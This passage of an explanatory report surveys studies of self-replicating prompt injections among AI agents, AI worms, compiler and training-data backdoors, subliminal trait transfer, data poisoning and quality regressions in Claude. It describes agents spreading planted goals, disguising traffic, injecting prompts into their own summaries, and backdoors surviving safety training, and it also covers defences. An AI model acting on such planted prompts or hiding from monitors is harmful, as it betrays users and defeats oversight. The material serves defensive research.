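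In the chain, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune again. Even when its own instructions contained the prompt, it deleted the prompt and warned its partner. Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted nearly as well, though less so when its instructions were otherwise empty. But GPT-5.4, which had resisted the AI-supremacy belief in the team, was about as susceptible to these prompts as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. A model's response to one kind of prompt is therefore weak evidence of how it will respond to another.

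### Spread through shared files

Unlike the agents in these experiments, most people's AI assistants don't talk to each other, but their users send each other reports and spreadsheets. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) simulated 36 groups of 3 to 12 people. Each person's assistant had a private memory and read and wrote files only when asked. One file contained a planted goal and instructions for passing it on. The goals ranged from a preference for a soft drink to repeatedly running software of the attacker's choice.

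In the main version of the attack, the infected assistants sent their drafts to the attacker's server, which restored the full text of the prompt so that it did not fade as prompts did in other chains. In the table, the first hop is infection by the original file, and each later hop is one assistant infecting another through a file.

| Model | Assistants that adopted the goal | Runs that reached hop 2 | Runs that reached hop 4 |
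|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38% | 57% | 24% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 47% | 67% | 44% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 92% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 98% | 93% | 76% |

Many of these chains stopped because the simulation ended. After a correction for this, GPT-5.6 Luna still lost half its surviving chains every two hops, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro lost very few. The attack was weaker without the attacker's server. On DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the only model tested this way, it fully infected 21 percent of assistants and reached a second hop in 30 percent of runs.

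The same study also ran three larger groups of 30 assistants, with three infected files at the start. Assistants infected early went on to infect 1.3 to 2.1 others on average. These measured reproduction numbers allow a rough check on the final-size equation. For one starting infection in a large population, R values of 1.3 and 2.1 predict final shares of 42 and 82 percent. Starting with three of 30 assistants infected raises the predictions to 57 and 85 percent. The attack reached between 60 and 100 percent of assistants, depending on the model and the group. These figures are higher partly because infected files stayed in circulation. The simulated groups also had enough connections to keep outbreaks from dying out trivially.

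Infections grew roughly linearly, by about one assistant every two time steps. An assistant that read an infected file usually adopted the goal, but most files that assistants read were clean. Transmission was also uneven. Of the infected assistants, 53 percent infected nobody, and the most infectious 20 percent caused 69 percent of transmissions. In one run, a single file directly infected 14 assistants over 41 time steps. Including the infections that spread from those assistants, the file led to 22 of the run's 30 infections.

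Finding a prompt that works can take a lot of effort. The attack on GPT-5.6 Luna took 4,002 trial runs to develop. The researchers gave up on Grok 4.6 after 571 runs, when the prompt was reaching a second hop about a fifth of the time. They think a more determined attacker might have succeeded, which is plausible because the attack on Luna had looked similarly weak at that stage.

### Attempts outside the laboratory

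Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, gave self-replicating prompts many agents to spread through. *Share-Borne AI Virus* cites a count of 506 posts in 72 hours that contained prompt injections aimed at AI readers. Papadopoulos and colleagues removed a spam campaign of about 700,000 posts and searched a similar number that remained. They found that about 400 accounts had written roughly 2,000 posts that tried to start something like a chain.

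None of the chains clearly spread from agent to agent. The most prominent was a request to post in a certain forum, save the request in memory, and repeat it in future posts. Some agents posted there, but seven accounts posting in sync produced most of the traffic, and the other posts stopped soon after theirs did. The team also built its own copy of the site and tried to evolve prompts for it, but no ordinary prompt infected an agent at the second hop. Agents trusted posts less than direct messages, and they mixed the prompt with so much other material from the site that their reposts no longer worked.

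Attackers may not be the only source of such prompts. According to *Share-Borne AI Virus*, OpenAI reported in September 2026 that self-copying prompts had emerged while it trained its models against attacks. The prompts copied themselves into emails, files and Slack messages, but OpenAI had seen no effect outside simulated tools. When an agent runs out of room for text, it summarizes its work so far and continues from the summary. Willison (2026), who blogs about AI security, pointed to a related report from OpenAI that some of its models in training had put prompt injections for themselves into these summaries. These injections pass from an agent to its own later self, so a check on messages between agents would not find them.

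### Worms that copy programs

A self-replicating prompt uses a model that someone else is already running. Another kind of worm copies its own program to each new machine and starts it there, as computer worms have done for decades. AI adds the ability to work out how to break into an unfamiliar machine.

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) reports a test of a worm in an isolated virtual network of different kinds of machines. The worm used a language model small enough to run on one GPU. To spread, the worm had to find a weakness in each machine, gain administrator rights, and start an independent copy of itself. Break-ins often failed, but the worm still spread because every successful copy could keep trying the remaining machines.

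A high failure rate therefore offers less protection against a worm than against a single attacker. If each attempt has a 5 percent chance of success, 50 independent attempts have a 92 percent chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not fully independent, because copies of the same program can all lack the same skill.

Copying a large model's weights would be harder still. At two bytes per weight, a model with 100 billion weights takes up 200 gigabytes, and the receiving machine needs expensive hardware to run it. A prompt of a few hundred words has neither problem, but it stops working if the models that receive it don't follow it.

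### Hidden or just not looked for

A hidden catastrophe would require a process that monitors miss, but most of these experiments had no monitor trying to stop the spread. The prompts in *Mind Viruses* appeared in plain language in the agents' messages and memory files, and many were conspicuous, with talk of resonance, awakening and the duty to carry on a memory. One infected agent's memory file described disguising its traffic as routine maintenance. This would matter if true, but the agents in that team made many grandiose statements, and this may have been one of them.

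The documents in *Share-Borne AI Virus* also carried their instructions as readable text. A general-purpose classifier could tell infected memories from clean ones without error. At least 96 percent of infected assistants sent files to an outside server, and a company could see these transfers in its network logs. OpenClaw, the software used in the experiment, did not screen what assistants wrote to memory, and it let them contact outside servers by default.

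Two of the experiments came closer to real concealment. A person might see nothing wrong with an adjusted image like the one in *Agent Smith*, although the infected agents' harmful output would reveal the infection. In *Thought Virus*, no message mentioned the animal, so Weckbecker and colleagues argue that the bias would get past filters that look for malicious content. They may be right, but the agents still told each other how much they liked a three-digit number. A monitor for odd behaviour could detect those messages, even if it couldn't identify the number's effect. The hidden effect was also the weakest in any of these experiments, and it would probably not spread between different models, because the links between numbers and animals vary from model to model.

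The evaluation of the program-copying worm covered breaking in and replicating in a test network, but did not require the worm to evade detection.

These experiments are therefore much stronger evidence for the second of the four conditions, spread, than for the third. But readable traces help only if someone reads them, and in July 2026 OpenAI's agents worked inside the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, for days before anyone detected them.

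### What stops the spread

Each defence lowers one of the three factors in R. Filters, warnings and resistant models lower the chance of transmission, and limits on shared memory reduce contacts. Quarantine cuts an infected agent off from the others, which shortens the time it can infect them.

An imperfect filter can still end an outbreak. If R is 2, a filter that stops 60 percent of transmissions lowers it to 0.8. Cohen, Bitton and Nassi built a filter for Morris II that compares what an assistant writes with what it has read, since a self-replicating prompt has to appear in both. It caught every worm in their tests and wrongly flagged 1.5 percent of harmless cases. The memory classifier in *Share-Borne AI Virus* also caught every infected memory from the main attack, but it flagged 4 of 24 harmless memories that resembled instructions. People would soon turn off a filter that made their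 assistant lose a sixth of their genuine standing requests. Neither filter was tested against attacks designed to evade it.

Lee and Tiwari proposed a simpler measure, labelling each message to show that it came from another agent. This significantly reduced infections when they combined it with other defences, such as telling the model to be careful with outside text.

A short warning had the strongest measured effect. Papadopoulos and colleagues added a paragraph to the agents' standing instructions that described self-spreading ideas and told the agents not to pass them on. The four action prompts stopped spreading completely, and some warned agents persuaded infected ones to delete the prompt. The team then tried to evolve prompts that could get past the warning, but after 15 generations and more than 150 attempts on Claude Haiku 4.5, none spread beyond one hop.

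The warning works because these prompts must openly ask to be copied, and it tells the agent to look for such requests. Papadopoulos and colleagues could not rule out a prompt that leads agents to spread it without asking. Making agents more suspicious of each other may also hinder cooperation. In *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues simulated teams in which an attacker controlled one agent. Safety instructions and planted memories of having refused a malicious request both reduced the spread, but tended to make the agents worse at working together.

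Restricting where agents can write may have fewer drawbacks. If agents could not edit their own standing instructions, an infected agent might pass on the prompt only 17 percent of the time, the rate Papadopoulos and colleagues measured for prompts saved in other files. It would then infect about one in six of the agents it met, instead of one in two. This estimate is rough because the agents that chose other files may have differed in other ways, and an attacker could design a prompt for the restricted system.

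Starting with the most widely read agents and files would also help. In the larger groups in *Share-Borne AI Virus*, the three assistants that infected the most others were each the most widely read in their run. If a company could block all transmission from the most infectious 20 percent, an R of 2.1 would fall to roughly 2.1 × 0.31 = 0.65. In practice, the company would have to choose agents by readership before knowing which would infect the most others, so the reduction would be smaller.

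There is less direct evidence about quarantine, but the formula for R shows how fast it must be. An agent that infects two others per cycle, as in the lower *AgentWorm* projection, must be isolated within half a cycle on average to bring R below 1. That leaves 12 hours to notice the infection and respond if a cycle is a day, but only 30 seconds if agents exchange messages every minute. At that speed, a program would have to isolate the agent without waiting for a person to decide.

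Clearing an agent's memory is not enough if the prompt also exists elsewhere. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) describes attacks that survive a restart because the agent automatically reloads the infected file. A shared document can also reinfect an assistant whose memory has been cleared, and in one simulated group this restarted an infection that had stalled for more than 20 time steps. Papadopoulos and colleagues expect that, once a large part of a network is infected, its operators would have to reset most of the infected agents at the same time or give them immunity first. To do that, an operator needs a list of every file the agents have written since the infection began and a way to tell which ones carry the prompt.

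## Hidden traits passed on through training data and software builds

If a fault is in the tool that builds the agents' software, or in the text that trains the next model, clearing the agents' memories and files doesn't remove it, because every rebuild puts it back. Upgrading to a new version may not help either.

### A compiler that restores its own backdoor

Programmers write source code, which other people can read. A compiler turns it into an executable, a file of machine instructions that is very hard to read. The compiler is itself a program, and programmers often compile a new version of it with an older one. Ken Thompson, who co-created the Unix operating system, explained in his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), how a backdoor could survive from one version of the compiler to the next.

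Thompson began with two harmless facts. A program can print an exact copy of its own source code, and the copy can include any amount of extra material. A compiler can also retain information that is no longer in its source code. His example is a new escape code for the vertical tab, which is character number 11. The programmer writes the number 11 into the compiler's source, compiles it and installs the result. The installed compiler now translates the escape code to 11, so she can replace the number in the source with the escape code itself, leaving the number only in the executable.

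The backdoor combines the two. An attacker changes the compiler so that it recognises two programs. When it compiles the Unix login program, it adds a second password that works for any user. When it compiles the compiler itself, it adds the code for both changes to the new copy. The attacker compiles this version once, installs it, and restores the original source. The source of both programs then shows nothing wrong, but rebuilding them from it with the installed compiler adds the backdoor again.

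Thompson had actually built the backdoored compiler in 1975. Cox describes in *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler* (2023) how he got the code from Thompson and ran it in a simulator. The code consists of 99 lines and a 20-line script. Thompson let another group at Bell Labs copy the altered compiler to see whether they would find the backdoor. A bug in his code made the compiler slightly larger each time it compiled itself. The group noticed the growth and eventually broke the copying mechanism, which left them with a clean compiler. Accounts differ on whether they understood what they had removed.

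The surviving version doesn't have that bug, but it can still be detected. In Cox's run, the altered compiler took up 12,918 bytes and the clean one 10,724, so anyone with a clean executable could have seen the difference. But a clean executable is hard to get when the only compiler on the machine is the altered one.

### Checking one compiler with another

Thompson concluded that no amount of reading source code can protect people who use untrusted code. A practical answer came from Wheeler, in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, his 2009 dissertation, which developed an idea of Henry Spencer's. Suppose that A is a suspect compiler that supposedly compiled itself, and T is an unrelated compiler. The test works as follows:

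1. Compile A's source with T, which gives a new compiler, B.
2. Compile A's source again, this time with B, which gives C.
3. Compare C with A, bit by bit.

B's machine code differs a lot from A's because T translates in its own way. But if A has no hidden backdoor, both are translations of the same source, so they should turn the same input into the same output, and C should be identical to A. If A does have a backdoor, C lacks it and the two files differ. If a different compiler built A, the first step uses that parent compiler's source instead.

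Wheeler's formal proof assumes that T can compile the source and that the parent compiler always produces the same output from the same input. It also assumes that T has no backdoor that affects this test, although T can be slow, incomplete or even malicious in other ways. An attacker would therefore have to corrupt both compilers, and the defender can choose T after the attack has taken place.

Real tests are often less diverse than this. The developers of GNU Mes, a small compiler used to build other software from scratch, got identical results on three operating systems, but all three used versions of the same compiler, GCC. A later test used a different compiler. The test also checks only that the executable matches its source, so it would miss a backdoor written openly in the source.

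Known attacks on build tools have mostly been cruder than Thompson's. In 2015, by one estimate, more than 4,000 iPhone apps contained malicious code because their developers had used a counterfeit copy of Xcode, Apple's programming software. The counterfeit added the code to apps whose own source was clean, but it didn't need to reinfect later versions of Xcode to do so.

AI models are harder to check in this way. Developers now train many models partly on text that earlier models wrote, so one model can help to build the next, just as one version of a compiler builds the next version. But nobody can read a model's weights and confirm that they match the training data. Repeating a large training run is expensive, and two runs seldom produce identical weights unless the developer has set them up to do so.

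### A preference hidden in numbers

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, tested whether a model could pass on a trait through unrelated data. They told a teacher model, GPT-4.1 nano, that it loved owls, and asked it to continue lists of random numbers. They kept only the answers that consisted entirely of correctly formatted numbers. Then they used 10,000 of those answers to train a student, a fresh copy of the same model that hadn't been given the instruction about owls.

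After training on numbers generated by a teacher model that favoured owls, the student model named the owl as its favourite animal about 60 percent of the time, up from about 12 percent. Numbers from a teacher with no favourite animal did not have this effect. Another experiment used a teacher that had become broadly hostile after training on insecure code. Cloud and colleagues removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, but the student still gave harmful or hostile answers to almost 10 percent of open-ended questions, while the original model gave none. Traits also passed through computer code and written reasoning.

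The transfer generally failed when teacher and student had different base models, except between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which reportedly started from the same initial weights.

Cloud and colleagues offered a theorem that explains this condition. Suppose teacher and student start with the same weights, and the teacher takes one small training step, d, that makes it like owls more. Let J be the matrix that describes how the model's outputs on some unrelated input change when its weights change. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jd. If the student takes a small step to reduce the squared difference, that step is proportional to JᵀJd, where Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped. The part of the student's step that points along d is proportional to

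d · JᵀJd = |Jd|².

A squared length can't be negative, so the student moves toward the teacher or, at worst, perpendicular to d. Since d was a gradient descent step on the teacher's training loss, the student's step can't raise that loss either, to a first approximation, whatever the unrelated input was. If the student and teacher start with different weights, the calculation involves two different matrices, and the result can be positive or negative.

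The theorem shows that the student moves toward the teacher but not how far, so the change could be too small for a user to notice. It also assumes tiny training steps and a student that matches the teacher's full outputs, whereas the owl experiment used many steps and only the numbers the teacher wrote.

### When the transfer fails

Most later experiments used low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves computing resources by leaving the original weights fixed and training a small addition to them. The rank sets how complex this addition can be. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. A love of cats transferred best at rank 8 and a love of eagles at rank 64, while a love of dolphins didn't transfer at any rank.

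The effect also depended on the system prompt, the text that a model reads before each conversation. Nief and colleagues trained students on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher under a prompt that called the model ChatGPT. At rank 8, the students mentioned wolves in 97.9 percent of answers under the same prompt, but in only 0.9 percent under a prompt that called them Qwen, their real name. The untrained model's rate was 8.9 percent. This dependence on the prompt makes the channel unreliable for passing on a trait, but it also makes a trait easier to miss, because a tester who used the Qwen prompt would have seen no sign of it.

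Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, suggest that an instruction to love cats shifts the model's internal activity in roughly one fixed direction, called a steering vector, and that a student trained on the model's numbers learns a similar shift. They added the vectors for 16 animals, one at a time, to an untrained model. Four vectors had no effect on the model's stated preference, and the same four preferences did not pass through the numbers. As in the other study, animal preferences passed only under low-rank training.

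Small changes to the data can also stop the transfer. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) cites earlier findings that shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the text removes the signal. It explains this by treating the teacher as roughly a random network, whose outputs change in ways that have no meaning for any model with a different internal structure.

These results make it less likely that a trait would pass silently into a new flagship model, since developers normally update all the weights when they train one. They are less reassuring about the many customised models that companies make with LoRA. Cloud and colleagues also got strong results through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and OpenAI doesn't publish the details of its method.

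Inspecting the training data can sometimes reveal the signal. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes SALVE, a method that approximately recovers the teacher's instruction from the data, even for datasets that barely changed the student. This could help people who screen training data, but the teachers in the experiments got their trait from a prompt, and a trait acquired in training might be harder to put into words.

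### From favourite animals to backdoors

A preference for owls is easy to produce with a one-line instruction. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, October 2026) reported tests of more complex traits. The researchers trained one teacher to count letters and another to answer in French whenever the question contained a female name. They altered a third teacher's internal activity so that it cheated at chess. The students learned from unrelated material: general questions and answers for the counting task, and number sequences for the other two.

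| Trait | Comparison | Student | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts letters correctly | 27.3% (original model) | 59.8% | 95.2% |
| Answers in French after a female name | 0% (after a male name) | 23.5% | 95.5% |
| Tries to cheat at chess | 10.9% (original model) | 58.3% | Nearly always |

The French result matters most here because the student acquired both a behaviour and its trigger from data that contained neither. It also responded to female names that were not in the teacher's training data. Results for the three students ranged from 15.0 to 38.8 percent.

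Dubiński and colleagues had to take extra steps to make the traits transfer. For the French and chess results in the table, they trained the student on the teacher's probabilities for up to 32 possible next tokens (words or pieces of text) at each position, instead of only the token the teacher chose. Developers often do this when they train a small model to imitate a large one. For the backdoor, the researchers also took two less common steps: they kept only the half of the answers most characteristic of the teacher, and they restricted LoRA to certain layers. A student trained on only the chosen numbers needed 4.5 million sequences instead of 90,000, and its French rate peaked at 17.0 percent before falling to 8.5 percent. A student with a different base model learned nothing about counting letters.

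Hostile or harmful behaviour can pass in a similar way. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) trained students on harmless prompts with a misaligned teacher, one that gave unsafe or untruthful answers. The trait passed even when the student generated all the text itself and the teacher only scored it. Filtering the teacher's text would not help in that case, because the student is not trained on any of it.

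In all three experiments in the table, the trait was weaker in the student than in its teacher. The average French backdoor kept about a quarter of its strength. As a rough projection, if every later generation lost the same share, the rate would fall from 23.5 percent to 5.8 and then 1.4 percent. Thompson's compiler, by contrast, copies its backdoor in full every time. A fading trait could still do harm if one teacher had thousands of students, but it would need reinforcement to last for many generations.

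### A habit that training rewarded

Training did reinforce one trait in products that millions of people used. After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the word "goblin" appeared 175 percent more often in ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to an optional "Nerdy" personality. A reward meant to encourage a playful style had tended to give higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins.

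The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's answers and 66.7 percent of its mentions of goblins. Mentions per answer were almost 80 times as frequent with that personality as in other answers. But during training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI also found many mentions of goblins in the data used to fine-tune GPT-5.5, some of which earlier models had written. It describes a loop in which a rewarded habit appears more often in a model's answers, and training on those answers strengthens the habit. It doesn't measure how much of the increase came from reused answers and how much from the reward.

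OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training by then, so it had the habit too. Employees noticed the habit as soon as they tested the model, and OpenAI added an instruction to suppress it.

The goblins were harmless, and anyone could find them by searching for the word. A tendency to approve slightly unsafe code would be harder to find because no keyword would reveal it. OpenAI might still have found it by comparing model versions, but only if it had measured that tendency.

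### How few documents can plant a backdoor

Outsiders can also add material to a model's training data, for example by publishing web pages that the developer later collects. Security researchers call this data poisoning. Many had assumed that an attacker would need to control a certain percentage of the data, which would make larger models harder to poison.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and added documents to the training data in which a trigger phrase came before random text. About 250 of these documents were enough for the attack to work at every model size, but 100 did not work reliably. The largest model needed no more poisoned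 documents than the smallest, although it was trained on more than 20 times as much clean data. The 250 documents made up about 0.00016 percent of its training text.

The planted behaviour was narrow. The model produced gibberish when the trigger phrase appeared and otherwise worked normally. The researchers chose this behaviour because they could measure it easily during training. The experiment shows that a rare fault in the data can remain harmful as the dataset grows. It doesn't show that 250 documents could give a model a lasting hidden goal, or that 250 would be enough for models far larger than 13 billion parameters.

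The type of poisoning also matters. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) adapted subliminal learning so that a planted preference passed between model families and survived data filtering. The strength of the preference depended on the percentage of the data that was poisoned, not the number of poisoned examples.

### Models trained on their own output

Training on text written by other models can also degrade a model, even when the text carries no hidden trait. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) drew wide attention to this problem with *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it write new text, trained the next model on that text, and repeated the process. By the ninth generation, the model continued a passage about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with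 different-coloured tails.

The main cause is that rare material disappears. If a fact appears in one of every 10,000 passages, a sample of 10,000 passages will miss it with probability (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000, or about 37 percent. A model trained only on that sample cannot recover the fact, so the losses add up over the generations.

Keeping the original data largely prevents model collapse. Shumailov and colleagues found only minor degradation when they kept 10 percent of it in each generation. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared training each generation only on new data with training it on all the data accumulated so far. In a simple statistical model, replacing the old data makes the error grow in proportion to the number of generations. If the data accumulate, the error never exceeds about 1.64 times its first-generation value.

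Full collapse is therefore mainly a risk for developers who discard the human-written text, which few have reason to do. But keeping old data protects only against the loss of information, because a developer who keeps everything also keeps any poisoned documents.

### What the impossibility proofs assume

Two theorems seem to suggest that some hidden faults can never be found. In *Computer Viruses: Theory and Experiments* (1984), Fred Cohen proved that no program can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether it is a virus. Suppose such a detector, D, existed. Someone could then write a program that runs D on itself, spreads if D labels it harmless, and does nothing if D labels it a virus, so D would be wrong either way.

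The proof rules out only a detector that gives a correct answer for every program. A practical scanner can answer "unknown", and a company can refuse to run whatever the scanner doesn't recognise. The proof also constructs a different program to defeat each detector, so it doesn't show that a single virus can escape all of them. Similar reasoning rules out a perfect detector for many kinds of ordinary bug, but engineers still routinely find such bugs.

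In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir (2022) proved that an attacker can hide a backdoor in a machine learning model. Their first method uses a digital signature, a string of bits that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can check. The altered model behaves normally until its input contains a valid signature, and then it gives the answer the attacker wants. Nobody without the key can find such an input in a realistic amount of time, so no feasible amount of testing can distinguish the altered model from the original. This assumes that the signature scheme is secure and that the tester can only submit inputs and read outputs. Someone who examined the model's internal structure might find the part that checks signatures.

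Their second method escapes detection even by an examiner who sees all the weights and the training data. It applies to simple models in which the first layer consists of random numbers and only the last layer is trained. The attacker picks numbers that look random but contain a secret pattern. The proof assumes that a certain mathematical problem is too hard for any practical computer to solve, as cryptographers believe. It doesn't cover how developers train large language models.

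Both constructions need a malicious trainer who hides the backdoor with cryptography. If a signature has a one in 2^128 chance of appearing at random, ordinary use will practically never trigger the backdoor, so it is dangerous only while somebody with the key wants to use it. Accidental defects have no secret key, and those that cause harm have triggers that occur in ordinary use, like the numbers that exposed the faulty GPUs at ByteDance. Testing can reach those triggers. The theorems therefore limit what testing can prove about an untrusted supplier, but they provide almost no information about how long an ordinary fault will stay hidden.

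### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender may not need to detect a backdoor at all. Goldwasser, Shafer, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, showed that some backdoors can be removed by someone who can't tell whether they are there. The simplest case is a task whose correct answer is a linear function f, for which

f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r).

To avoid running the model on an input x that might contain a trigger, the defender picks a random r, runs the model on x + r and on r, and subtracts the second output from the first. In a setting where both inputs look random, an attacker who chose x controls neither. If the model is wrong on 1 percent of random inputs, the result is wrong at most 2 percent of the time. The defender can repeat the process with new values of r and take the most common answer.

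This works because the defender knows something about the structure of the correct answers. The 2024 results cover tasks that are close to linear functions, polynomials and certain other mathematical forms. Nobody knows of a comparable structure for writing an email or a program.

For language models, the usual substitute is more training, and the evidence that it works is mixed. Askin and colleagues found that a small, narrow set of good examples, or a well-behaved teacher, removed most of the misalignment from their models. But that misalignment was visible in the models' answers. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) planted backdoors that survived standard safety training.

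A developer who can't remove a trait with confidence can go back to a version from before it appeared. The makers of the programming language Go prepared for this with their compiler. Cox explains that they always build it with an earlier release and never require it to compile itself, so anyone can repeat the whole chain of builds from Go 1.4. An AI developer could prepare similarly by keeping old base models and a record of which model wrote each piece of training text. Going back would still mean paying for a new training run, and the developer would have to know roughly when the trait appeared.

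## Slow degradation that looks like normal variation

A developer can go back to an earlier version of a model only after someone notices that the current one has got worse. Noticing can take weeks, although the fault may affect users from the first day. The quality of a language model's answers varies even when nothing is wrong, so one extra bad answer in a hundred doesn't stand out. A fault that ruins every answer for a few users can also escape notice, because it hardly changes the average.

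### Healthy to the monitor, broken to the user

Cloud engineers call one version of this problem gray failure. *Gray Failure* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2017), a study of incidents at Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, defines it as a case where a system is unhealthy according to at least one person or program that uses it, but healthy according to its own failure detector.

In one of their examples, some customers' virtual machines (simulated computers that share physical ones) had severe network problems. A management program was supposed to detect such problems from a regular "heartbeat" signal sent by each virtual machine, then start a repair. But the physical computer collected that signal internally and forwarded it, so the heartbeat bypassed the broken connection and kept arriving. The management program did nothing until a customer complained.

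According to Huang and colleagues, such faults often begin as latent faults too minor to affect anyone, become gray failures, and may end as complete failures that the detector registers. An alarm for latent faults would give the earliest warning, but it would often be false because most latent faults are harmless. Huang and colleagues mainly advise measuring what users experience, for example by counting network traffic inside the virtual machine.

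Language models are prone to gray failure because a server that returns prompt, fluent and wrong answers passes any check of speed or uptime.

### Three bugs in Claude

In early August 2025, users began to complain that Claude, Anthropic's language model, was giving worse answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the decline to three bugs in the systems that run the model.

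The first bug appeared on 5 August and initially sent 0.8 percent of requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers meant for much longer texts. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across its servers increased the share, which reached 16 percent in the worst hour, on 31 August. Once a request had gone to the wrong server, the user's follow-up messages tended to go there too. About 30 percent of those who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, during this period had at least one message misrouted. The bug was much rarer for customers who used Claude through other companies' clouds, where the share peaked at 0.18 percent on Amazon's service and stayed below 0.0004 percent on Google's.

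The second bug came from a faulty configuration that Anthropic deployed on 25 August. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been rare, so an English answer might contain a Thai word, or a program might contain an obvious syntax error. The bug affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September.

The third bug had been latent for months. In December 2024, engineers found that Claude sometimes dropped the most probable next token when it ran on Google's TPU chips, and they added a workaround. In late August 2025 (the postmortem gives both the 25th and the 26th), they deployed what they believed was a proper fix and removed the workaround. This exposed the latent bug, which was in a fast approximate method of finding the most probable tokens and sometimes made it return completely wrong results. Whether the bug appeared depended on which operations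 ran before it and whether debugging tools were on. It affected Haiku 3.5 and probably some requests to two other models.

Anthropic normally checked changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, but these did not reveal the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a damaged answer can still earn full marks. Anthropic says it also relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. Its privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported, which made the bugs harder to reproduce. The three bugs caused different symptoms on different platforms, so their combined effect looked like random variation.

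Anthropic could not at first distinguish users' complaints from the usual range of feedback, but by late August they were frequent and persistent enough for it to open an investigation. Engineers did not immediately connect a jump in complaints on 29 August with a routine change made that day. In its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic credits detailed user reports with helping it identify and isolate the bugs.

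### A second round in Claude Code

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published in April 2026, traces another series of complaints to three changes in the product built around the model service. The service itself was working normally this time.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning Claude did before answering, because some users were waiting so long that the program seemed frozen. Anthropic told users about the change, but many found the product less intelligent, and the company reversed it on 7 April.

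The second change, on 26 March, was meant to delete Claude's old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug made the deletion repeat at every later turn, so Claude increasingly lost the record of why it was doing what it was doing. Code reviews, automated tests and use by Anthropic's own staff did not reveal the bug, which affected only sessions that had been idle. An unrelated display change also hid it in most command-line sessions.

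On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction to keep answers short. Several weeks of testing had shown no harm, but one evaluation in a broader set later showed a 3 percent drop, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

The headline of InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) describes the three changes as overlapping. According to Anthropic's dates, only the first two overlapped, for 12 days. The third began six days after the second ended.

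| Fault or change | Began | Fixed or reversed | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouted requests | 5 August 2025 | 4 September | 30 |
| Wrong characters | 25 August 2025 | 2 September | 8 |
| Dropped tokens, Haiku 3.5 | 25 or 26 August 2025 | 4 September | 9–10 |
| Dropped tokens, Opus 3 | 25 or 26 August 2025 | 12 September | 17–18 |
| Less reasoning by default | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | 34 |
| Deleted reasoning | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | 15 |
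| Instruction to be brief | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | 4 |

The last column gives an upper limit on the detection lag, since engineers must recognise a problem before they fix it. The lag was roughly three weeks for the misrouted requests, from 5 August until the investigation opened. It was between one and two weeks for the deleted reasoning, because Anthropic says it needed over a week to find and confirm the cause. The brevity instruction lasted only four days, but Anthropic was already investigating complaints by then.

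Some users collected better evidence than a general impression. TechRadar's *Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks* describes how Stella Laurenzo, an AI director at the chip company AMD, analyzed more than 6,800 Claude Code sessions. An automatic check recorded each time Claude gave up early, avoided responsibility or asked for unnecessary permission. The count rose from zero in early March to about ten a day. But Laurenzo dated the decline to around February, before the first of Anthropic's three changes, so either her date is too early or the postmortem doesn't explain everything she saw.

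### How many trials a small drop takes

Suppose an agent completes 80 percent of its tasks, and a new version completes 79 percent. In a test of 1,000 independent tasks, chance alone typically moves the measured rate by

√(0.80 × 0.20 / 1,000) ≈ 0.013,

or 1.3 percentage points. The real drop is smaller than that, so the worse version will often get the better score.

A larger test can separate them. Engineers commonly accept a 5 percent chance of announcing a difference when there is none, and ask for an 80 percent chance of detecting a real one. The second figure is the test's power. The number of trials needed for each version is then

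n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.79 × 0.21) / (0.80 − 0.79)² ≈ 25,600,

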